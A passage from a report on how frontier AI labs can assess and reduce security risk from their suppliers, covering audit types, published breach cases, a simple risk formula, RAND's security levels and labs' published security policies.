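Delve's statement about who issues reports doesn't settle the main accusation, because an independent firm could issue a report whose conclusions Delve had drafted. The accuser's anonymity makes the allegations harder to assess. Inc. names Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x among the customers moving to competitors, but these decisions show lost trust and don't establish fraud.

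Captain Compliance reports that Delve has since left Y Combinator, the startup investor that backed it. The published accounts mention no ruling by a court, a regulator or an accounting body, so the allegations remain unproven.

On 30 March LiteLLM said it would seek both certifications again with help from Vanta, one of Delve's competitors, and find its own independent auditors. The announcement did not mention Delve. LiteLLM later announced the new report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. It is unclear whether the period the auditors examined overlapped with the 136 days in 2026 when LiteLLM left an exposed master key active.

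No public evidence connects Delve's alleged shortcuts to the March breach. A careful auditor might have objected that every step of LiteLLM's pipeline could read its publishing credentials, because SOC 2 covers access to sensitive systems. But the standard's criteria are broad and do not require a company to pin its scanner to a fixed version, so LiteLLM could probably have passed an honest audit with the same weakness.

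### Questionnaires

Questionnaires depend on the supplier's honesty and on its knowledge of its own systems. The US government has also relied on self-reporting. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, cite a White House memorandum that required organisations to attest to their own use of secure development practices.

There seems to be no good study of whether suppliers' answers to security questionnaires predict breaches. Such a study would need many suppliers' answers, which are usually confidential, and a record of which suppliers were later breached. A survey of how many customers send questionnaires, or how far they trust the replies, would not test this.

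The published cases suggest that honest answers to questionnaires can be wrong. If a customer had asked Grafana on 12 May 2026 whether it had replaced every leaked credential, Grafana would have said yes and believed it. Cloudflare would have given the same answer after the Okta breach of 2023. Questionnaires are probably more useful for facts the supplier certainly knows, such as whether it keeps signing keys in ordinary code repositories or how long it stores customers' data.

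### Outside ratings

Rating firms can score suppliers without their cooperation, so researchers can compare the scores with later breaches. Choi and Johnson (2021), in *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, matched 257 US hospitals that had reported a breach between 2014 and 2019 with 331 similar hospitals that had not. They used Bitsight's ratings, which run from 250 to 900, and counted only ratings from before each breach. Each additional point was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach, which compounds to about 45% over 100 points.

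The estimates for individual scores are much less precise. Hospitals rated 400 had an estimated 38% chance of a breach in a given year, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.5% to 74%. For scores of 450 and above, the interval included zero, and most hospitals scored between 600 and 780. The paper's summary gives a range of 14% to 33% for poorly rated hospitals, while its discussion gives 38% to 49%.

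These percentages are all too high for an ordinary hospital, because the matching made breached hospitals far more common in the sample than in reality. The study started with about 4,800 hospitals and 257 breaches over six years, or roughly 1% a year. It is useful evidence that ratings and breaches are related, but a customer should not treat a supplier's score as a direct measure of its risk.

The insurance broker Marsh McLennan found that the Bitsight rating and 13 of its components correlated with security incidents, according to Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings* (2022). Bitsight says the comparison covered thousands of organisations. Marsh McLennan chose the method, but Bitsight released the results and sells the ratings.

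Neither study separates breaches that came through a supplier from other breaches. Choi and Johnson point out that many hospital breaches involved lost or stolen records or staff mistakes. A rating may reflect how carefully an organization runs its computers in general, and Cloudflare's two incidents suggest that this is a poor guide to how well a particular boundary will hold.

### Penetration tests

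Penetration testers attack a system as an intruder would, so they can find weaknesses the supplier doesn't know about. No large study seems to have compared suppliers that commission such tests with those that don't. The closest evidence comes from smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Their developers often pay specialists to search the code for flaws before launch.

*Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) linked nearly 10,000 audit reports to thousands of cryptocurrency services launched between January 2020 and January 2025, and to more than 300 breaches. In the raw data, audited services were breached more often than unaudited ones. This doesn't mean that audits do harm, because services with riskier designs are more likely to commission an audit. The researchers tried to correct for this in several ways, including matching similar services,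 and found no reliable difference in breach rates between services with any audit and those with none.

Audits by leading firms were associated with fewer breaches, as were bug bounties, in which a service pays outsiders for each flaw they find after launch. Landsman and colleagues suggest that a one-off audit loses value as the code changes, while a bounty programme keeps running. They acknowledge that their corrections cannot completely rule out that other differences between the services explain the results.

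These results apply only loosely to AI suppliers. Smart-contract auditors read a limited body of code, whereas the intruders in the TeamPCP cases mostly got in with stolen credentials. Still, the findings on quality and timing are relevant to a supplier that tests its systems once a year.

LiteLLM's experience in 2026 also shows how much the scope of a test matters. Dholakia and Jaff write that after the March attack, LiteLLM brought in Veria Labs, a security testing firm, to review its application and the planned changes to its pipeline. Veria Labs also confirmed that the last 20 releases showed no sign of compromise. The October intruder came in through an experimental platform for AI agents, using a key that LiteLLM first exposed in May.

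### Scorecard and known flaws

OpenSSF Scorecard rates a GitHub project out of ten on each of 18 practices, such as reviewing code before accepting it, and combines the scores into a weighted total. Anyone can run it without asking the project's maintainers, so it is one of the few audits that cover volunteer-run projects, which rarely have SOC 2 reports.

Zahan and colleagues studied 2,422 npm and PyPI packages with reported vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. Packages with higher total scores for security practices had more of these flaws, about half a flaw more per point. One likely reason is popularity, since the packages averaged 72 million downloads and heavily used software attracts more people looking for flaws. The individual practices explained at most 12% of the variation in vulnerabilities between packages.

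*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), a larger study, reversed the main result. It examined 146,951 npm packages and compared projects of similar age, size and popularity. Those with above-median totals had about 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities, against an average of 16.4. But they took about 75 days longer to replace dependencies with known flaws, although larger and newer projects with high totals were faster.

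The better result may be partly circular, because Scorecard itself checks for unfixed vulnerabilities, and Zahan and Williams took many of their vulnerability counts from that check. Unless they removed the check from the total score, projects with fewer vulnerabilities would automatically score higher.

Neither study measured break-ins. The attackers in the Trivy, LiteLLM and Axios cases stole credentials or took over accounts, and the number of known flaws in a package is not a good measure of that risk. A study of whether Scorecard predicts hijacked packages would be more useful, and the growing lists of malicious releases should make one possible.

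### How complete SBOMs are

An SBOM is useful only if it lists the components a project actually contains. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used SBOM tools on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared each tool's list with the project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency. One of the tools was an earlier version of Trivy, the scanner that attackers compromised in March.

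| Tool | Average share of JavaScript packages listed | Average share of Rust packages listed |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

Most of the JavaScript gap comes from development dependencies, packages that programmers use to build and test software but do not ship with it. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 shipped dependencies and none of the 4,930 development ones. In projects that used other package managers, it listed both kinds.

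Omitting development dependencies from a component list makes sense for a customer who wants to know what is in the finished product. But it leaves a serious gap in defending against supply-chain attacks, because build tools run on machines that hold credentials. Nx, the build tool that attackers tampered with in 2025, is typically a development dependency. Prado and colleagues argue that a project needs two lists, one for the product and one for development.

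Without a lockfile, Syft and Trivy produced empty component lists. This matters especially because such projects are also more likely to install a malicious new release automatically. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) recommends lockfiles as a remedy for incomplete lists. In Python, the language of LiteLLM, some tools ignore dependencies with no pinned version, according to *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024). *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found no explicit version for 74.4% of the dependencies it detected.

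Software that someone installed by hand is even harder to list. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 ready-to-run images on Docker Hub, which found that 51% contained such software and that leading tools missed between 30% and 70% of these installations. It also cites a test in which nine scanners examined the same application and reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies.

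None of the three tools that Prado and colleagues tested filled in the supplier's name for any component. A lab could therefore use the tools' lists to see which packages it uses, but would have to find out elsewhere who maintains them.

### What audits could have caught in the published cases

The table shows whether each audit could have revealed four of the failures beforehand. These are judgements based on what each audit examines, and nobody has tested them experimentally.

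| Audit | LiteLLM's unpinned scanner | Leaked keys left active | Passwords in Cursor's stored records | Irregular's connected test machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Unlikely | Possible, if the auditor sampled the right key | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Questionnaire | Only if it asked about pinning | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Outside rating | No | No | No | No |
| Penetration test | Possible, if it covered the pipeline | Possible | Likely, if testers had the supplier's access | Likely |
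| Scorecard | Unlikely | No | No | No |
| SBOM | No | No | No | No |

Scorecard checks for unpinned dependencies, but it would probably have missed LiteLLM's. In 2022 the check covered GitHub's automated jobs, shell scripts and the files that describe Docker images, according to Zahan and colleagues. LiteLLM ran its pipeline on another service, CircleCI. OpenAI's floating tag was in a GitHub job, which the check covers. Dholakia and Jaff have since added zizmor, a tool that flags unpinned dependencies and leaked credentials.

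The leaked keys needed a more direct check. LiteLLM had marked its master key for cancellation, but the key still worked, and anyone who tried every key on the cancellation list would have found this out. An auditor normally examines only a sample of a company's records and could easily have missed that key.

A general test of Cursor's defences might have missed the passwords in its session records, because Fireworks was allowed to read the area where they were stored. Testers who started with Fireworks' access and searched for anything resembling a password would have had a good chance of finding one.

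Irregular would probably have stated on a questionnaire that its test machines were offline. A trial connection from one of them would have shown that they were not.

Trying to use a key or make a connection works best in these cases because the organisations were mistaken about their own systems. Audits that rely mainly on documents or questionnaire answers tend to repeat the mistake. Direct tests cover less, however, and a customer usually needs the supplier's permission to run them.

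### Locating a bad package after an attack

SBOMs do badly in that table because they list components without showing which are malicious. Someone has to find the malicious code first. In LiteLLM's case, the research firm FutureSearch says it first reported the problem to PyPI, and its researcher Callum McMahon says a bug in the malware caused the crash that exposed it.

Once the warning is out, a customer has to find every machine that installed the bad version. A company with an accurate SBOM for each build can search for LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 and get an answer in minutes. Without one, it may have to ask each team, and people often don't know about packages that were installed as dependencies of other packages. This speed is the strongest case for SBOMs, because the stolen credentials stay useful to the thief until the owner cancels them.

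A component list (SBOM) has to match the build it describes. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for about 40 minutes, so weekly SBOMs could list a clean version before and after that period even if a build in between had installed a malicious one. Records of what each machine downloaded would show whether it had received a malicious version.

SBOMs should help more in slow attacks, such as those on XZ Utils and SolarWinds, where the compromised version had weeks or months to spread. A cooldown does little against these attacks, so the two measures complement each other.

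Finding the malicious package is only part of the response. Grafana knew that the malicious code had run on its build machines, but it missed one of the credentials those machines could reach. An SBOM would not have given Grafana the complete list of credentials it needed, because an SBOM lists components, not credentials. It also would not have helped Notion or Uber, whose data was on Fireworks' machines or accessible through Fireworks' login.

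No study seems to have measured whether companies with software bills of materials (SBOMs) find where they are exposed or rotate their credentials sooner than companies without them. The argument for SBOMs is plausible, but it rests on how they work rather than on measured results. Researchers could test it after the next large attack by asking victims when they identified each affected machine and what records they used.

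### Audit duties in law

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The scope of these audits will determine whether they protect a lab from attacks through its suppliers. If auditors check a developer only against its own published safety framework, they will examine suppliers only as far as the framework covers them. An auditor who examined the developer's credentials could find a supplier's login with too much access, but would need the supplier's cooperation to inspect the supplier's own systems.

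The same limit applies to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. A duty to protect model weights, for instance, would affect a lab's dealings with its cloud host but have little effect on a labelling firm that never holds weights.

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require software bills of materials (SBOMs) for software products sold in the EU, Prado and colleagues write. They warn that the choice of tool alone could leave a company's list incomplete without anyone noticing, and they want the standards to specify which dependencies a list must include.

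Sharma argues in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* that after an attack, an organisation using an AI system cannot rely only on its supplier's public statement and must record what the incident meant for its own systems. For a company that used OpenAI's Mac applications in May 2026, this would mean recording which machines had them and when each one received the update. Sharma adds that not every supply-chain attack counts as a serious incident under the AI Act.

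## Models and expert assessments: chains, shared suppliers and security levels

A lab cannot learn from an audit how likely an intruder is to reach it through a supplier this year, or which remedy would reduce that risk most. A short formula helps with both questions, though nobody has measured its inputs.

### A formula for supplier risk

Suppose a lab has n suppliers. Each has a chance p of a breach in a given year, and each breach has a chance q of letting the intruder into the lab. The chance that any one supplier lets an intruder into the lab is therefore pq. If the suppliers' breaches are unrelated, the chance that none of them does is (1 − pq)^n, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − pq)^n.

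The table uses invented inputs, so only the comparison between the rows matters.

| Remedy | Suppliers (n) | Breach chance (p) | Chance a breach opens the lab (q) | Yearly chance of at least one opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| Better suppliers | 50 | 2.5% | 10% | 12% |
| Better segmentation | 50 | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer suppliers | 25 | 5% | 10% | 12% |

The three remedies have nearly the same effect because pq is small, so the result depends almost entirely on n × p × q, the average number of openings a year, which is 0.25 in the first row. The choice between them therefore depends on which number is easiest to halve. A lab has little control over p, and there is little evidence that audits lower it. It has much more control over q. For example, Okta's address rule made its stolen Drift token useless to the intruders who tried it. A lab can also reduce n,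 but then it has to do the work itself or go without.

Real suppliers differ in how much access they have. Suppose that five of the 50 run systems such as logins and releases, so that a breach at any of them has a 91% chance of compromising the lab, while for the other 45 the chance is 1%. The average is still 10%, and the yearly risk is still about 23%. Dropping all 45 minor suppliers would lower that risk only to 21%, while halving q for the five important ones would lower it to 13%. A lab that counts its suppliers without ranking them by access could therefore spend most of its effort on those that add little to its risk.

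### Breaches that arrive together

The formula treats breaches as independent, but suppliers often use the same software. A compromise of a shared component such as LiteLLM can expose many of them within hours.

In the extreme case, all 50 suppliers depend on one component, and a breach of that component compromises every supplier. If the component has a 5% chance of being breached each year, the chance that at least one supplier gives attackers access to the lab falls from 22% to about 5%, because the breaches all happen together, in about one year out of 20. In such a year, though, an average of five suppliers give attackers access, and the security team has to deal with all of them at once.

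The remedies also no longer work equally well. With 50 suppliers breached at once, at least one is almost certain to let the intruder through, so halving the number of suppliers or halving q lowers the yearly risk only from 5.0% to 4.6%. Halving the chance that the component is breached still halves the risk. Segmentation would have to cut q from 10% to about 1.4% to have the same effect. Real labs fall somewhere between this case and the independent one. The more a lab's suppliers have in common, the more it gains from asking them to use cooldowns and from knowing which components they share.

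Several labs can also be compromised at once. If two labs use separate suppliers, each with p at 5% and q at 10%, the chance that both labs are compromised through their suppliers in the same year is 0.0025%. If the labs share one supplier, the chance is 0.05%, or 20 times higher. Each lab's own risk from its supplier is 0.5% either way, so a lab that calculates only its own risk has no reason to avoid the supplier that everyone else uses. The factor of 20 assumes that the two labs' boundaries fail independently. If they fail for the same reason, as several labs' tests did at Irregular, the factor can be as high as 200.

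### A simulation of shared AI suppliers

The closest published simulation, Leytes's *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026), models 60 AI suppliers that provide 220 banks with tools such as fraud screening. At each step, a breached supplier has a 10% chance of infecting any given supplier that shares a bank with it, and an 18% chance of recovering. While infected, it may impair the banks it serves, especially those that rely on it heavily. Badly impaired banks then pass losses to other banks through the debts between them.

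| Where the breach starts | Average number of banks impaired at the peak (of 220) |
|---|---|
| Two of the five most critical suppliers at once | 187 |
| One of the most critical suppliers, with repairs taking twice as long | 152 |
| One of the most critical suppliers | 128 |
| One supplier of middling importance | 71 |
| Ten minor suppliers at once | About 27 |
| One minor supplier | 12 |

Leytes concludes that concentration matters more than the number of suppliers. The paper describes the result for ten minor suppliers (27) as an order of magnitude below that for a single hub (128), but it is about a fifth as large.

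All the data are synthetic, and Leytes warns against reading any of the numbers as a forecast. Part of the main result comes from how the data were generated. Critical suppliers were given more customers, so the largest serves 194 banks and the median supplier 32, and a breach at the largest was bound to do more damage. The spread between suppliers also rests on a strong assumption, that a breached supplier has a 10% chance of infecting each supplier it shares a bank with. An average supplier shares a bank with about 41 others, so most breaches reach many suppliers very quickly. Breaches do sometimes pass between suppliers, as from Trivy to LiteLLM, but no published evidence supports the 10% rate.

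The simulated banks have no segmentation of their own, which is the remedy a lab controls best, and their recovery depends on how fast suppliers make repairs. The simulation can therefore show why slow repairs are costly, but it can't compare the benefits of using fewer suppliers with those of better segmentation. No similar simulation of frontier labs seems to exist.

### A measured map of dependencies

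In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) chose 48 open-source projects that together could make up a complete AI system, from collecting data to answering users. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production. They then used each project's package manager to list everything it would install.

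The 48 projects list 4,664 direct dependencies, or 11,508 packages when indirect dependencies are included. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they depend on add another 309 million, nearly four times as many.

More than half of the projects' own code belongs to shared infrastructure, such as build systems and monitoring tools, which every stage of AI development uses. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that a breach in one of these components can reach data collection, training and inference. Their map of which projects use which others shows the farthest a breach could spread, but not how likely it is to spread that far, since many packages run without access to anything worth stealing.

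The count is too low in that it omits indirect dependencies of projects written in C and C++. It may be too high for a frontier lab that has written its own replacements for some of the 48. Either way, 50 is a poor guess for n once open-source packages count as suppliers. With 11,508 packages, a one-in-10,000 chance of breach for each and q at 10%, the formula gives a yearly risk of 11%. Ending half of a lab's commercial contracts would not change that figure, because it covers only open-source packages.

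Cesarano and Monperrus also point out that models can't be checked by rebuilding them. Anyone can rebuild a suitably designed program from its source code and compare the result with the published copy. But two training runs of the same model never produce exactly the same weights, so a lab that trains on a cloud host's machines can't detect tampering by repeating the run. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest rebuilding and comparing the steps around training that do give identical results, so that only the training itself would have to be taken on trust.

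### RAND's five security levels

Expert judgement partly makes up for missing measurements. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It proposed five security levels, each describing the defences that would probably stop attackers of a given strength. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. These levels rate a lab's defences, whereas the five outcome levels applied to the cases above rate what an intruder obtained.

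| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks about suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The lab checks the reputation of important software before adopting it |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | The security team reviews every new supplier |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Any supplier that could reach sensitive material has security to match the lab's own; the lab tracks all installed software |
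| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Only approved applications run on devices with access; all software meets a provenance standard called SLSA Level 3 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The lab builds its software itself or gets it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community |

SL3 is the most relevant level to the published cases. Mercor and the contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models could both reach sensitive material, so a lab at SL3 would have had to confirm that each was as secure as the lab itself. RAND doesn't specify how. A SOC 2 report would be weak proof, because the supplier has a lot of say over its scope.

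SL3 also limits how long a cooldown can be, because it requires critical security updates to be installed within two days on staff devices and within seven on production systems. A one-day cooldown leaves time for both. A seven-day cooldown without exceptions would miss the deadline for staff devices and leave no margin on production systems.

RAND noted that SLSA does not cover a package's dependencies or rule out tampering with the source code, so SL4 also requires the lab to verify the whole dependency tree. Two years later, attackers published malicious TanStack packages with valid provenance attestations.

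Some of RAND's measures would protect the weights however the intruder got in. From SL3 onwards, one option is to limit how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and RAND's example is a one-gigabyte monthly quota for each approved researcher. An intruder with one researcher's account would then need more than 80 years to copy a one-terabyte model. With 50 accounts it would take 20 months, or two months if a tenth of the data were enough to be useful, a possibility RAND tells labs to allow for. A cap on the total is therefore safer than individual quotas alone, and RAND suggests a cap below 1% of the weights' size per year.

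The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over the details of SL3. They disagreed more deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Nobody has tested whether organisations that meet a given level suffer fewer breaches, so the levels are informed opinion. They also cover only the theft of weights, not misuse of legitimate access, so a lab could meet a high level and still have outsiders use an unreleased model through a contractor's login.

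### Work since 2024

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its first draft standard, is designed for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion. Under the draft, the most sensitive models stay on a network with no outside connections. Its acknowledgements include current security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, who may not agree with the whole draft.

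On suppliers, Thiergart and colleagues would have a lab:

- keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by how critical each one is
- assess every supplier continuously against the same baseline
- write its security requirements into contracts so that they also bind subcontractors, and check its suppliers' own suppliers and the firms that supply those
- develop critical components itself where the supply-chain risk is unacceptable

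Most of these provisions refer to existing NIST guidance and add little detail. Given the formula, the ranked inventory is the most useful provision, because it identifies the few suppliers for which lowering q matters most. The draft also treats outside data as a possible carrier of attacks. Such data would go to an isolated area for automated screening and human review, although Thiergart and colleagues concede that current screening cannot reliably catch sophisticated attackers.

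Thiergart and colleagues also recommend a diverse supply base where feasible, which seems to conflict with having fewer suppliers. Whether it does depends on how the lab arranges its suppliers. If two suppliers each hold a copy of the same data, an intruder needs to breach only one, and the yearly chance of that is 9.75% when p is 5%. If the lab places two encryption devices from different makers one after the other, as the draft requires for links between sites, an intruder has to defeat both, and the chance falls to 0.25% if the two fail independently. A second supplier also protects a lab against losing a service, but that doesn't help keep its data secret.

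Official standards are following. The agenda for a July 2026 NIST workshop (NIST, 2026) lists presentations on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a framework for AI data centres from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST also invited comments until 25 September on draft guidance for AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, suggests the guidance may shape federal purchasing rules and commercial practice.

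Two other publications explain why a high security level is hard to reach. A later RAND report extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques behind progress in AI. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a lab can't guard them all in one place as it can weights. Some also reach labelling and evaluation firms through outsourced work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that machines in a training cluster exchange enormous amounts of data, which makes traditional segmentation less useful. An intruder who reached the cluster's management systems could affect all of it. A low q is therefore easier to achieve at the edge of a training cluster than inside it.

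### What labs' policies say about suppliers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, bases its security measures on what AI models can do. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft of weights, such as central control over outside applications and software updates. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously. This provision is the most relevant to the attacks on Axios and TanStack, though it does not mention cooldowns or pinning.

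For models that could help create novel weapons or automate AI research, Anthropic's policy says adequate security would probably be roughly in line with RAND's SL4. For models that could automate AI research, it also recommends controls on what contractors and employees, including the chief executive, can do. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Its plan for models that automate AI research includes ambitious security research and central logs of all critical development work, but these measures fall short of a promise to reach SL4.

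The division between plans and recommendations dates from February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's reason for the change was that less careful developers would take the lead if it slowed down alone. The same argument applies to suppliers, since a lab that demanded SL4 from its labelling firms would bear the cost itself, while competitors using the same firms would share the benefit.

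Anthropic has also narrowed the range of threats that its protections must meet. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), a May 2025 change removed all sophisticated insiders from the scope of the security standard then in force, which had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. This matters for suppliers because someone using a contractor's valid login looks much like an insider. It is unclear from the history whether a supplier's employee counts as an insider.

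In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans that were more specific about software. It planned to scan every incoming package, require provenance metadata, keep a full software inventory, let only approved programs run on staff devices, and hold exercises that simulate a supply-chain attack. These measures would address several of the faults in the 2026 cases, but Anthropic has published no measurements of how well they work.

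OpenAI's published terms for outside testers, by comparison, name no technical safeguards.

### Bringing work in-house or limiting access

RAND's recommendations offer support to both sides of the argument over in-house work, depending on the security level. SL5 allows outside software only if an extremely reliable source develops or recommends it. At SL1 and SL2, RAND considers existing products safer than in-house ones, because a lab that invests little in security is more likely to introduce new flaws than to remove old ones.

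The best argument for cutting suppliers is that a lab can't fix systems it doesn't control. It can't rotate a supplier's internal credentials, and it often learns of a breach only when the supplier reports it, as Notion did from Fireworks. Labs also share suppliers, so doing the work in-house removes an industry-wide point of failure, a benefit that a lab's own risk estimate leaves out. RAND doubted that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict security review at SL4, because they have so many dependencies. Labs would have to invest heavily in securing them or build their own.

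Moving work in-house adds salaries and brings more people and code inside the lab's boundary. Suppose a lab replaces 25 of its 50 suppliers with its own teams and halves their breach chance to 2.5%. If those teams have wider access, so that a breach now has a 40% chance (q) of opening the rest of the lab, the yearly risk rises from 22% to 31%. With these invented numbers, the move lowers the risk only if q for the new teams is below 20%. Labs also make their own mistakes, as Anthropic did when it published Claude Code's source code.

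The case for keeping specialists is strongest for evaluation and security testing. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) defines third-party evaluation as an assessment by an organisation distinct from the developer, so a lab that evaluated its own models would lose the independence that gives such assessments much of their value. RAND requires outside reviews from SL2 and an elite outside team from SL3. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* names the firm's chief executive, Dan Lahav, as a co-author of the RAND report, and he has a commercial interest in its advice because Irregular sells such testing. But the advice also reflects a real problem, because staff who built a system share its designers' blind spots.

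Limiting specialists' access also has drawbacks. At SL3, RAND wants the outside testing team to see the lab's code and designs and to have an employee's credentials, because testers who see less will miss more. It also expects any supplier with such access to be as secure as the lab. Few small firms could meet that standard, so a lab that enforces it may be left with two or three testers that every other lab uses too. Keeping access narrow also takes continual work, because someone has to set each supplier's permissions, check that they still match the job and cancel them when it ends. Several of the published chains began with permissions that nobody had cancelled.

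Much of the disagreement is about whether a supplier can do its job with little access. An analytics or labelling firm usually can, so sending it less data and issuing it narrow credentials is cheaper than bringing the work in-house. Login, signing and publishing systems can't work without powerful access, so the argument for running them in-house is much stronger, provided that the lab separates them from its other systems as carefully as it would an outside firm. Giving evaluators temporary access on machines that the lab controls would preserve their independence and reduce what could be stolen from them in a breach.

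Neither approach solves the hardware problem, because no lab can quickly replace its chip makers. Thiergart and colleagues advise labs to negotiate security features during chip design, since nobody can add them afterwards. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that governments map the data-centre components that come from China and move their production to more trusted places, which would also take years.
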